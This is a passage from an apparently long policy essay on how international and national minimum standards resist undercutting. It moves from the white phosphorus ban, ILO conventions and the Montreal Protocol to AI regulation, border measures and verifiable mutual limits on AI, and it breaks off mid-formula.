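Matches were an unusually easy case. The harm came from a single ingredient that should be banned outright. A chemist could detect it in a match from any shop, so no country had to open its factories to foreign inspectors. A substitute did the same job for slightly more money.

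### The International Labour Organization

The victors of the First World War founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919, partly to deal with this kind of competition. According to the preamble to its constitution, a country that fails to adopt humane working conditions hinders other countries that want to improve their own.

Each member country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two from the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. The delegates can adopt a convention, a treaty on some aspect of work, by a two-thirds majority. Governments must then put the convention before their legislatures, usually within a year, but they do not have to ratify it. Those that ratify it must report regularly on how they are applying it. A committee of independent legal experts reads the reports, and a committee of the conference questions governments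 in public about the worst cases.

Unions, employers' groups and other governments can also start formal proceedings, which may lead to a commission of inquiry. If a government ignores the commission's recommendations, Article 33 of the constitution allows the conference to take whatever action it considers wise to secure compliance. The 1919 version mentioned economic measures, but members removed those words in 1946.

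The conference first used Article 33 in 2000, against Myanmar, over forced labour. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with the country, and lifted most of these measures in 2012 after reforms. It used the article again in 2023, against Belarus for suppressing independent unions, and in 2025, against Myanmar's new military government. The conference has therefore used the article only three times in more than a century. A threat can work without being carried out, but governments that violate conventions have had little reason to expect consequences worse than embarrassment.

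### Whether labour standards race downward

If the preamble is right, we would expect countries to weaken their labour standards when their competitors do. *A race to the bottom in labor standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) tested this with data on 135 countries over 17 years, using spatial estimation, a statistical method for measuring how much one country's policy depends on the policies of others. It found that a cut in standards elsewhere led to lower standards at home, and that the effect was clearer in enforcement than in law. An earlier draft, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), found the same pattern in 148 developing countries.

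Repealing a safety law is a public act that unions can fight, but a government can stop hiring inspectors without a vote. Much of the erosion in safety standards therefore happens through weaker enforcement, which a review of the laws alone would miss.

Standards have not necessarily fallen overall. Countries can also follow each other in raising standards, and on these estimates an improvement in one group of countries should help workers elsewhere. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, by Im and McLaren, presents a theoretical model in which countries choose stricter standards when they trade than when they don't, because trade makes them richer and richer people want better conditions. But when more countries join the world economy, the extra competition can push standards down.

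An earlier draft by Im and McLaren (2021) reported no strong evidence for an effect of globalisation in preliminary tests. It also noted that the model was biased towards finding a race to the bottom, because it assumed that stronger labour rights could only deter investors. Some multinationals may prefer countries with strong rights because they want skilled workers or a good reputation with customers.

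Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Many studies rely on indices of collective rights, such as the right to form a union. Janz and Messerschmidt cite several warnings that these indices are a poor stand-in for working conditions. If a country protected unions better while its factories became more dangerous, a study using such an index would show an improvement.

It is even harder to establish whether ratifying a convention improves conditions, because the countries that ratify are often the ones that need to change least. Denmark and France had banned white phosphorus long before they signed the treaty at Bern. Anyone comparing signatories with other countries in 1907 would have credited the treaty with bans that came before it. The countries that joined later are better evidence that the treaty mattered, but some might have banned white phosphorus anyway once the safer ingredient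 became cheap.

### The platform-work convention

The ILO has extended its standards to management by software. On 12 June 2026 its conference adopted Convention No. 193, which covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) called it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for such work.

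On these platforms, software often decides who gets the next job, how much it pays and whether someone can keep working. Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), platforms must tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. If such a system makes a significant decision that harms a worker's access to work, the worker can ask for a written explanation. Workers can also ask for a review if the system withholds their pay or closes their account, and governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement".

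What counts as appropriate is open to argument. De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision, because a system that rechecks its own work with the same data and logic isn't really reviewing it. This reading is sensible, but De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and platforms may prefer a weaker one. Employers' and workers' representatives settled this part of the text in private, so there is little record of what they meant.

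The wide majority also required concessions. Governments may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if special problems arise, but they must explain why. Only workers with employee status are entitled to the minimum wage. Governments need only "give consideration" to similar protection for the self-employed, which is how platforms commonly classify their workers. Under another article, classification should follow the facts of the work, which helps if the rule is enforced.

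Like other ILO conventions, this one sets minimum standards. De Stefano points to Article 19(8) of the ILO's constitution, under which no convention can weaken a national law that treats workers better. But the convention binds only the countries that ratify it, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification, so June 2027 at the earliest.

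### The EU AI Act as a minimum standard

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets minimum standards for a whole market. It bans some uses of AI. High-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants or judges whether people can repay a loan, must meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Foreign companies must also comply if they sell AI in the EU, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

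The high-risk rules would cover the two lenders if they operated in the EU, but the rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
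| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for separate systems, such as those for hiring and lending |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside other regulated products |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the new bans and delays. The compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions reports that the August 2026 date for general-purpose models did not change, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role. So the EU weakened one part of its minimum standards, at least for a while, and strengthened others.

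The delay came about because the technical standards that companies needed to turn the Act's general requirements into specific procedures were not ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Without those standards, companies would not have known how to comply.

Competition probably contributed as well. Chatham House, a British think tank, says the EU has moved from safety towards competitiveness because of industry pressure, fear of American retaliation and worry about growth. During negotiations over the Act, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for the models that other AI products build on. A minimum standard stops the companies it covers from undercutting each other, but the governments that write it still compete with other governments.

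### State laws and pre-emption in the United States

In the United States, states have set the first binding minimums for the most capable AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Illinois has a third such law, SB 315.

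The dispute is over whether the federal government should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. His executive order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

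The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, argues that differing state AI laws are a burden. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimated that federal pre-emption of state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

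Complying with different state laws is a real burden for a small company that sells software in fifty states and can't afford a lawyer for each. The burden is a weaker argument against the laws on the most capable AI, because their main duties fall on a handful of very large developers. Different minimums also don't always conflict. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports everything within 72 hours meets both deadlines, though it still has to file separate paperwork with two agencies.

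Opponents worry that pre-emption would remove the only binding minimum standards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to do so over the past year was a statute.

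But pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. According to EPIC, the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law that the industry association had asked him to veto. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to.

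Congress could avoid a gap by replacing the state minimums with a national one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have pre-empted state laws for three years. Their reasons included the need for uniform rules, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a state floor into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far for the most capable AI, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

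In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what it would require:

| Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations) | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
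| Those that also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to judge whether their precautions are good enough |

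The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would go well beyond California's law, which doesn't require outside audits or let anybody block a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models while overriding state laws.

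The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing additional obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules, which would have offered some protection if the federal government lost interest. But if the rules proved too weak, no state could have gone further in those areas.

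Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand, much as Article 19(8) does for labour law. This answers Carson's objection but gives industry less uniformity than it wanted. It may also be hard to tell which law is more protective. If one state demanded faster reports while another counted more kinds of event as incidents, a court would have to decide how to compare them.

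So the effect of pre-emption on the minimum standard depends on what replaces the state laws. Striking them down without a replacement would bring back the reward for undercutting. A strong federal floor would extend protection to states that have no law, while a weak federal ceiling could leave California and New York with less protection than they have now.

### Why minimums for AI are hard to keep up to date

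The 10²⁶ threshold is a much weaker measure of danger than the presence of white phosphorus. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take a tenth of that in a little over three years, and will fall outside the rule while being just as dangerous. The summary of the FRONTIER Act says officials could raise the threshold but doesn't mention lowering it. Raising it would exempt developers of harmless models as large models become ordinary, but it wouldn't extend the rule to small, dangerous models.

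Written safety plans have a different weakness. If an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own plan, the company that promises least can pass most easily. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by having officials set minimum requirements for the plans and outside organisations judge the largest developers' actual precautions. The test these organisations apply is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That leaves much more room for argument than a ban on one chemical, particularly when the developer knows more than anyone else about both the benefits and the risk.

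Standards also take a long time to write and change. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its rules for hiring and lending software will take effect more than six years later. Companies can replace that software several times in that period. Leaving the details to regulators is quicker, but it gives regulators more power and companies more chances to lobby them out of public view.

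Negotiating standards internationally tends to weaken them as well as delay them. Chatham House warns that the UN, which works by consensus, may end up with AI rules that go only as far as the least willing country will accept. The ILO needs only a two-thirds vote to adopt a convention, so a few reluctant governments can't block one, but they can decline to ratify it. Either way, the countries most likely to undercut the others have the most influence over which rules bind them.

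Enforcement may be the weakest part. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, Chatham House reports, while industry estimates say the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because inspection costs far less than construction. But Chatham House also finds that regulators struggle to hire enough technical staff and often depend on what developers choose to tell them. Davies and Vadlamannati's results suggest that competition between governments does the most damage to enforcement.

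Fines also have to grow with what companies could gain by breaking the rules. The FRONTIER Act would fine most violations up to $1 million a day. A company in the top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $9 million a day, so even the maximum fine for a single violation might add only 11% to its costs. If skipping a precaution put it a month ahead of its rivals, it would pay up to about $30 million for that month, and only if it was caught. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

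## Trade measures that stop outsiders undercutting a standard

A minimum standard that binds only some competitors can reward the others for staying out. Suppose one country requires lenders to keep human reviewers and its neighbour doesn't. The neighbour's lenders can offer the same applicants cheaper loans online, and applicants who switch lose their human reviewer. This shift to lenders outside the rule is called leakage. If the rule prevents 100,000 unreviewed decisions at home but causes 30,000 more abroad, the leakage rate is 30%.

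Fear of leakage can keep governments from ever adopting a standard, even when little business would actually move. Trade measures are meant to reduce that fear. Some cancel the price advantage that outsiders gain by ignoring the standard. Others impose unrelated penalties on outsiders until they join.

### How much activity moves

The best evidence on leakage comes from research on pollution. A pollution haven is a country that attracts polluting industries through weak rules. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most.

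In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose sharply. They also found that the health of babies born within two miles of Mexican recycling plants worsened relative to that of babies born slightly farther away.

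But most industries don't move like this. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the research and found that strict rules had small effects on trade, jobs and the location of factories, mostly in industries that use a lot of energy. For most companies, wages, transport and closeness to customers matter more. AI services might shift abroad more easily than steel production, since a data centre abroad can answer a customer almost as quickly as one at home.

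Strict rules can also spread. When California set tougher emissions limits for cars, manufacturers had reason to build cleaner cars for other places too. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. The effect depends on a market too large for companies to abandon and on products that are expensive to make in several versions.

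Labour law seems to spread in a similar way. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Those that exported to countries with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves, but the link with how they treated workers in practice was weaker. This fits Davies and Vadlamannati's finding that countries compete more through enforcement than through legislation.

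Software companies can apply a strict standard everywhere or only where the law requires it, because they can often treat users in different countries differently at little cost. Shortly before the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company's terms to its American company's terms, which put them beyond the law's reach.

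### When joining pays

If outsiders don't adopt the rules on their own, members have to give them a reason to. A country that cares only about its own costs will join when complying costs it less than being excluded.

Suppose a country's exports to the members are worth 20% of its GDP, and it bears the whole cost of any tariff they impose. A 3% tariff would cost it 0.6% of GDP, which is enough to make it join if compliance costs 0.5%. If compliance costs 2%, the tariff must reach 10%.

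In general, the tariff has to be at least the cost of compliance divided by the share of GDP that the country sells to members.

| Sales to members, as a share of GDP | Tariff needed if compliance costs 0.5% of GDP | Tariff needed if compliance costs 2% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 50% | 200% |

These figures are optimistic. Buyers usually pay part of a tariff, and if the exporting country pays only half, the tariff has to double to have the same effect. The exporting country may also find customers outside the group. But as the group grows, fewer customers remain outside it and exclusion hurts more, so the first few members are the hardest to recruit.

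The benefit of the standard itself doesn't appear in the calculation, because an outsider can free ride on most of it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful treaty to combine a common standard with trade measures. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronics. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so the treaty would have achieved little if factories had moved to countries outside it.

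The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains how members closed their markets in stages. They stopped importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered banning products that were made using CFCs but didn't contain them, which would have covered many electronic goods. Experts advised against this in 1993 because CFCs often left no detectable trace in the finished product.

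A country could avoid the bans without joining the treaty. Article 4 let members trade with a non-member that met the limits and supplied data to prove it. Members also had a reason to persuade their customers to join, because from 1993 any CFCs they exported to non-members counted towards their own limits.

South Korea shows how the bans worked. Its factories supplied 36% of its CFCs in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient in CFCs. But it also exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, largely made with CFCs, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The ban on goods made with CFCs never took effect, but Korea had to take the possibility seriously when deciding whether to join.

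Trade restrictions alone did not bring in the poorer countries. India and China, which had almost 40% of the world's people and expected to need many more refrigerators, said they would join only if richer countries helped with the cost. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. In the joining condition, the bans raised the cost of exclusion, while the fund and the delay lowered the cost of compliance.

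Members could also tighten the treaty without negotiating a new one. The original text required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by 1998. Members repeatedly brought deadlines forward, and by 1992 they had agreed that developed countries would stop nearly all production by the end of 1995. Such adjustments bind every member six months after adoption. Adding a new chemical takes longer because countries have to ratify the change, and members treat a country that doesn't ratify as an outsider for that chemical.

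By 1993, world production and consumption of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) had fallen by about 60%. Consumption in China and India was still rising, as the Montreal Protocol allowed. Membership in the treaty became universal in 2009, according to the WTO.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The American agency NOAA (2026) reported that unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years, but that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level.

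Cheap substitutes helped the treaty a lot. American companies had argued that no affordable alternatives existed, but in 1986 DuPont, a major producer, announced that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years given the right incentives. Some turned out to be cheaper than CFCs. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year.

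The OECD therefore concluded that nobody could say how much the trade measures contributed by themselves. They probably mattered a good deal for exporters like Korea. But they applied to a product with good substitutes, so their success is weak evidence that countries would give up something they couldn't replace.

### Climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a similar approach to climate change, where the substitutes cost more. Member countries would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into each product, because its purpose is to make countries join.

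Without a penalty, each country counts only the climate damage it suffers itself. If ten equal countries each suffer a tenth of the damage, each sets its carbon price at a tenth of the level that would be best for all ten. Two countries can do better by cooperating. But as a group grows, the best price for the group rises further above the best price for each member, so members leave. In Nordhaus's simplest model, groups of more than two or three countries break up.

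Nordhaus then used a computer model with 15 countries and regions to test 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, none of them joined at any carbon price.

| Target carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| $25 | A 3% tariff achieves all the possible gains from cooperation |
| $50 | A 5% tariff achieves nearly all of them |
| $100 | Even a 10% tariff fails to bring in every region |

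Setting the target price too high can backfire. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50. Compliance was so expensive that most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and with few members, the tariff covered little trade.

Nordhaus considers whether the United States would join a club of high-income countries with a $25 price. It would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there were no tariffs, but $44.1 billion a year better off joining if there were a 4% tariff. Much of the difference comes from the revenue the United States would collect from tariffs on countries still outside, which would shrink as those countries joined.

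The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to forbid retaliation, but a country powerful enough to start a trade war might ignore such a rule. A less demanding club may be easier to keep together. In Iverson's 2024 paper on a two-tier club, the United States and the EU form the first tier, and other countries avoid tariffs if they price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price. Global emissions cuts are four and a half times larger than they would be without coordination, but only a third of the ideal amount. The plan also depends on an American government that wants to lead it.

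### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has a narrower aim than Nordhaus's club. It charges importers for the emissions behind certain goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, so that foreign producers don't gain an advantage over European ones that pay for their emissions. *EU CBAM 2026* (Zhou, 2026) describes the end of a trial phase in which importers only had to report emissions. The charge took effect on 1 January 2026 and will rise gradually until 2034 as the EU withdraws free emissions permits from its own producers.

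Suppose the full charge is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes. The importer owes €160 for each tonne of steel. If the exporting country has already charged the producer €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes only €60. The exporting country's government can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to the EU, without making the steel more expensive in Europe.

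Nordhaus doubted that border charges would persuade many countries to adopt a carbon price, because these charges affect only emissions from traded goods. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a border charge would barely affect its power stations.

Early responses are more encouraging than that, though mixed. India is seeking EU recognition for its own carbon credit trading scheme, according to Prokerala's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026). China extended its carbon market to steel, aluminium and cement in 2025, and Turkey passed a law that year to set up emissions trading. EU policy was not the only cause, since both countries had other reasons to act and China had planned the expansion for years.

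India has also objected to the charge. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU Trade Deal Set to Address CBAM Hurdles, Says Official* (2026), an official said that a trade deal with the EU would address India's concerns. In November, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) described the charge as a possible source of conflict at that year's UN climate conference.

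The cost of proving compliance can fall on the wrong companies. Wu (2026) reports in *‘It’s absurd’* that the new paperwork often hits smaller Chinese steel producers with greener technology hardest. Das (2026), in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, describes small Indian steel exporters facing higher costs and weaker European demand. A border rule for AI could similarly hurt a small foreign developer that was careful but couldn't afford to document it.

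### Labour rights at the border

Trade penalties can also target a single factory. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, workers can complain that a Mexican factory is denying them the right to organise or bargain collectively. The US government can then ask Mexico to investigate. If the two governments can't agree, a panel can hear the case. The United States can eventually remove the factory's tariff advantages, or block its goods after repeated violations.

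One of the first cases concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, where officials had found serious irregularities in a vote on the workers' contract. The workers voted again in August 2021 and rejected the contract. They chose an independent union in February 2022 and won an 8.5% pay rise that May. By early 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times, far more often than the ILO has used its strongest enforcement power. The mechanism is easier to use because the penalty falls on a company that can fix the problem, and because it avoids embarrassing the other government.

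But the mechanism mostly puts pressure on Mexico. Mexico has far fewer chances to bring cases, because an American workplace qualifies only if it is already under an enforced order from the US labour board. The mechanism also can't settle every old dispute. In 2024 a panel ruled that it had no jurisdiction over a conflict at the San Martín mine that began with a strike in 2007.

Import bans apply even to goods from countries that have made no such agreement. The United States has banned goods made with forced labour since 1930, but until 2016 a loophole allowed them in if American producers couldn't meet demand. Under another law, in force since June 2022, customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. This presumption helps because foreign inspectors can't investigate freely there. By August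 2025, officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion for checks under this law, though they later released some.

These figures measure how often officials act, but not whether fewer people work under coercion. A manufacturer can send goods with a clean supply chain to America and sell the rest elsewhere. In 2023, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found solar companies with separate supply chains like this. An EU ban on goods made with forced labour, due to apply from December 2027, should leave fewer places to sell such goods.

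### A minimum tax that makes undercutting pointless

The global minimum tax applies similar reasoning to countries that compete for companies by cutting taxes. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate.

Suppose a group makes €100 million in a host country that taxes profits at 5%. It pays the host €5 million, and its home country collects another €10 million to bring the total to 15%. If the host raises its rate to 15%, the group still pays €15 million, but the host keeps it all. The low rate therefore costs the host €10 million and doesn't attract the group. Bermuda, which previously had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals in 2025.

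If the home country refuses to collect the difference, other countries where the group operates can do so, so the home country can't protect its companies by staying out. Some competition remains because the rules let hosts charge less on a portion of profits linked to local staff and equipment, and hosts can offer certain subsidies instead of low taxes.

The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies in this way. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so, but dropped it after the other G7 countries agreed to look for an exemption. In January 2026, the countries in the tax agreement exempted groups with American parent companies from both the home-country top-up and the backup collected by other countries. The official reason was that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits.

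The American tax pools profits from different countries, so a group can partly offset income taxed at 5% in one country against income taxed at 25% in another. Host countries with low taxes may therefore again attract some of the world's largest companies. Hosts can still charge American groups their own 15% minimum, and many do, but they can choose not to.

### The shipping deal

Shipping looked like a good candidate for a global standard. Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and their owners can easily register them in a country with lax rules. But ships have to visit ports, and under the main treaty on pollution from ships, ports hold vessels from non-member countries to the same standards as those from member countries. If the major ports enforced a climate rule, owners would gain little by registering their ships elsewhere.

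In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved a draft rule that would have required ships to meet targets for cleaner fuel or pay for falling short. The payments would have helped developing countries reduce emissions from shipping.

The United States threatened trade, port and other restrictions on countries that supported the deal, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. President Trump attacked the deal in a public post the day before the October vote. Many delegates did not disclose their positions during the session, and The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* suggests that Trump's post may have made them nervous. Countries voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, with 21 abstentions, S&P Global reported.

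They postponed it again on 4 December 2026, even though most countries supported the core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Instead they approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes one option that would let companies that miss their targets invest in green shipping projects and keep the returns, so some might profit from falling short. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

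The joining condition works in reverse here, because the tariffs would penalise countries for supporting the deal. A small country that sells America goods worth 20% of its GDP would lose up to 2% of GDP to a 10% tariff. It would bear that loss alone, while the whole world would benefit from cleaner shipping. Nobody knows how many votes the threats changed, and some countries had their own worries about fuel supplies and cost. The deal could have handled outsiders once it was in force, but it failed because opponents used threats and delay before it got that far.

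### What could be the border for AI

A trade measure for AI would need something that developers outside the agreement want and can't easily get elsewhere, most obviously advanced chips, cloud computing or access to customers. It would also need a way to tell which of those developers comply.

Chips are the closest thing AI has to CFCs, since they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the majority of the most advanced chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

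Unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, these are meant to limit China's military and technological power, and China couldn't get them lifted by adopting a safety standard. They therefore give China no extra reason to be careful. To change that, governments would have to offer chips to any country that met the standard, including rivals who might use them for weapons. Cutting countries off also encourages them to make their own chips, much as Korea was moving towards making all its own CFCs, and the threat of exclusion weakens if they succeed.

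Cloud companies could refuse to rent computing power to developers that don't meet the standard. This would mostly affect smaller developers, because a large developer with its own data centres would lose little. The cloud companies would need to know who their customers were and roughly what those customers were doing, but a customer could hide behind a front company or split its work among several providers.

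Setting conditions on access to customers has the firmest legal basis so far. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will cover foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, as well as some foreign systems whose results people use there. A developer that earns €2 billion a year in profit from European customers should be willing to spend up to that amount each year on compliance. But it might comply only in Europe, or keep some products out. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new models that could process images, citing regulatory uncertainty.

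Complying only in Europe is enough to protect some values. If a lender gave human review only to European applicants, they would still get what the law promised them. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, Europeans would be in danger wherever the developer sold it. A border rule for that kind of risk would have to cover how the developer treats all its models, including those it never sells in Europe. Regulators could borrow the approach of the Xinjiang law and make the developer prove that it met the standard.

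### What would get past the border

Open-weight models are especially hard to exclude because anyone can download and run them. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people could still run the company's open models on their own computers. A developer that gives its model away may also have no local sales to lose, so the threat of losing customers does little to make it comply.

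Remote services are easier to block, because they have an operator and often take payments. Determined users can get around a block, but a bank or hospital usually can't risk breaking the law so openly. Controlling how foreign companies use AI to produce other exports is much harder. If a car designer abroad uses a forbidden AI system, the finished car may show no sign of it, just as a circuit board cleaned with CFCs looked like any other. Regulators can at least demand records from a foreign business that needs a local licence, as lenders often do, but they have less leverage over a company that only ships goods.

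Some of the most dangerous uses of AI involve no sale. A company could use a powerful model internally to speed up its research, and an army could use one to choose targets. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and international trade law has long allowed countries to make exceptions for their security. A government that thinks AI will decide a war is unlikely to give up AI to avoid a tariff.

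Large powers can refuse to adopt a standard more easily than small countries because they depend less on any one export market. In 2024 the United States sold the EU goods worth about 1.3% of American GDP. Even if Americans bore the whole cost of a 10% European tariff, they would lose about 0.13% of GDP, so the tariff would be enough to induce compliance only if the standard cost them less than that. A larger coalition could impose a heavier penalty, but the United States could retaliate against its members one at a time, as it threatened to do over shipping.

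## Mutual limits that rivals can verify

Neither the United States nor China can use tariffs to force the other into a common standard, because both are too large. They could still agree to the same limit on AI, each keeping to it only while the other does. No court or police force would enforce the deal, so it would last only if each side expected to lose more by cheating than it gained. That depends largely on verification, meaning checks by rivals or a third party that each side is complying.

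### When a limit enforces itself

Suppose two states agree to cap the computing power they use to train AI. Each gains 1 point a month from the deal, in money saved and accidents avoided. A state that secretly exceeds the cap gains 2 extra points a month until its rival finds out. The rival then abandons the deal for good, and the cheater loses its 1 point a month. Each state values a point next month at 0.9 points today, because governments are impatient and the deal might collapse anyway.

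If detection takes three months, a cheater gains 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 points and then loses cooperation worth 7.29, so complying is better. If detection takes four months, the cheater gains 6.88 points and loses only 6.56, so cheating is better.

Call the monthly gain from cheating g, the monthly value of cooperation c, the discount factor (0.9 here) δ, and the number of months until detection d. Cheating brings in g(1 − δᵈ)/(1 − δ) and costs cδᵈ/(1 − δ). Compliance therefore pays if

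g(1 − δᵈ) ≤ c·δᵈ.

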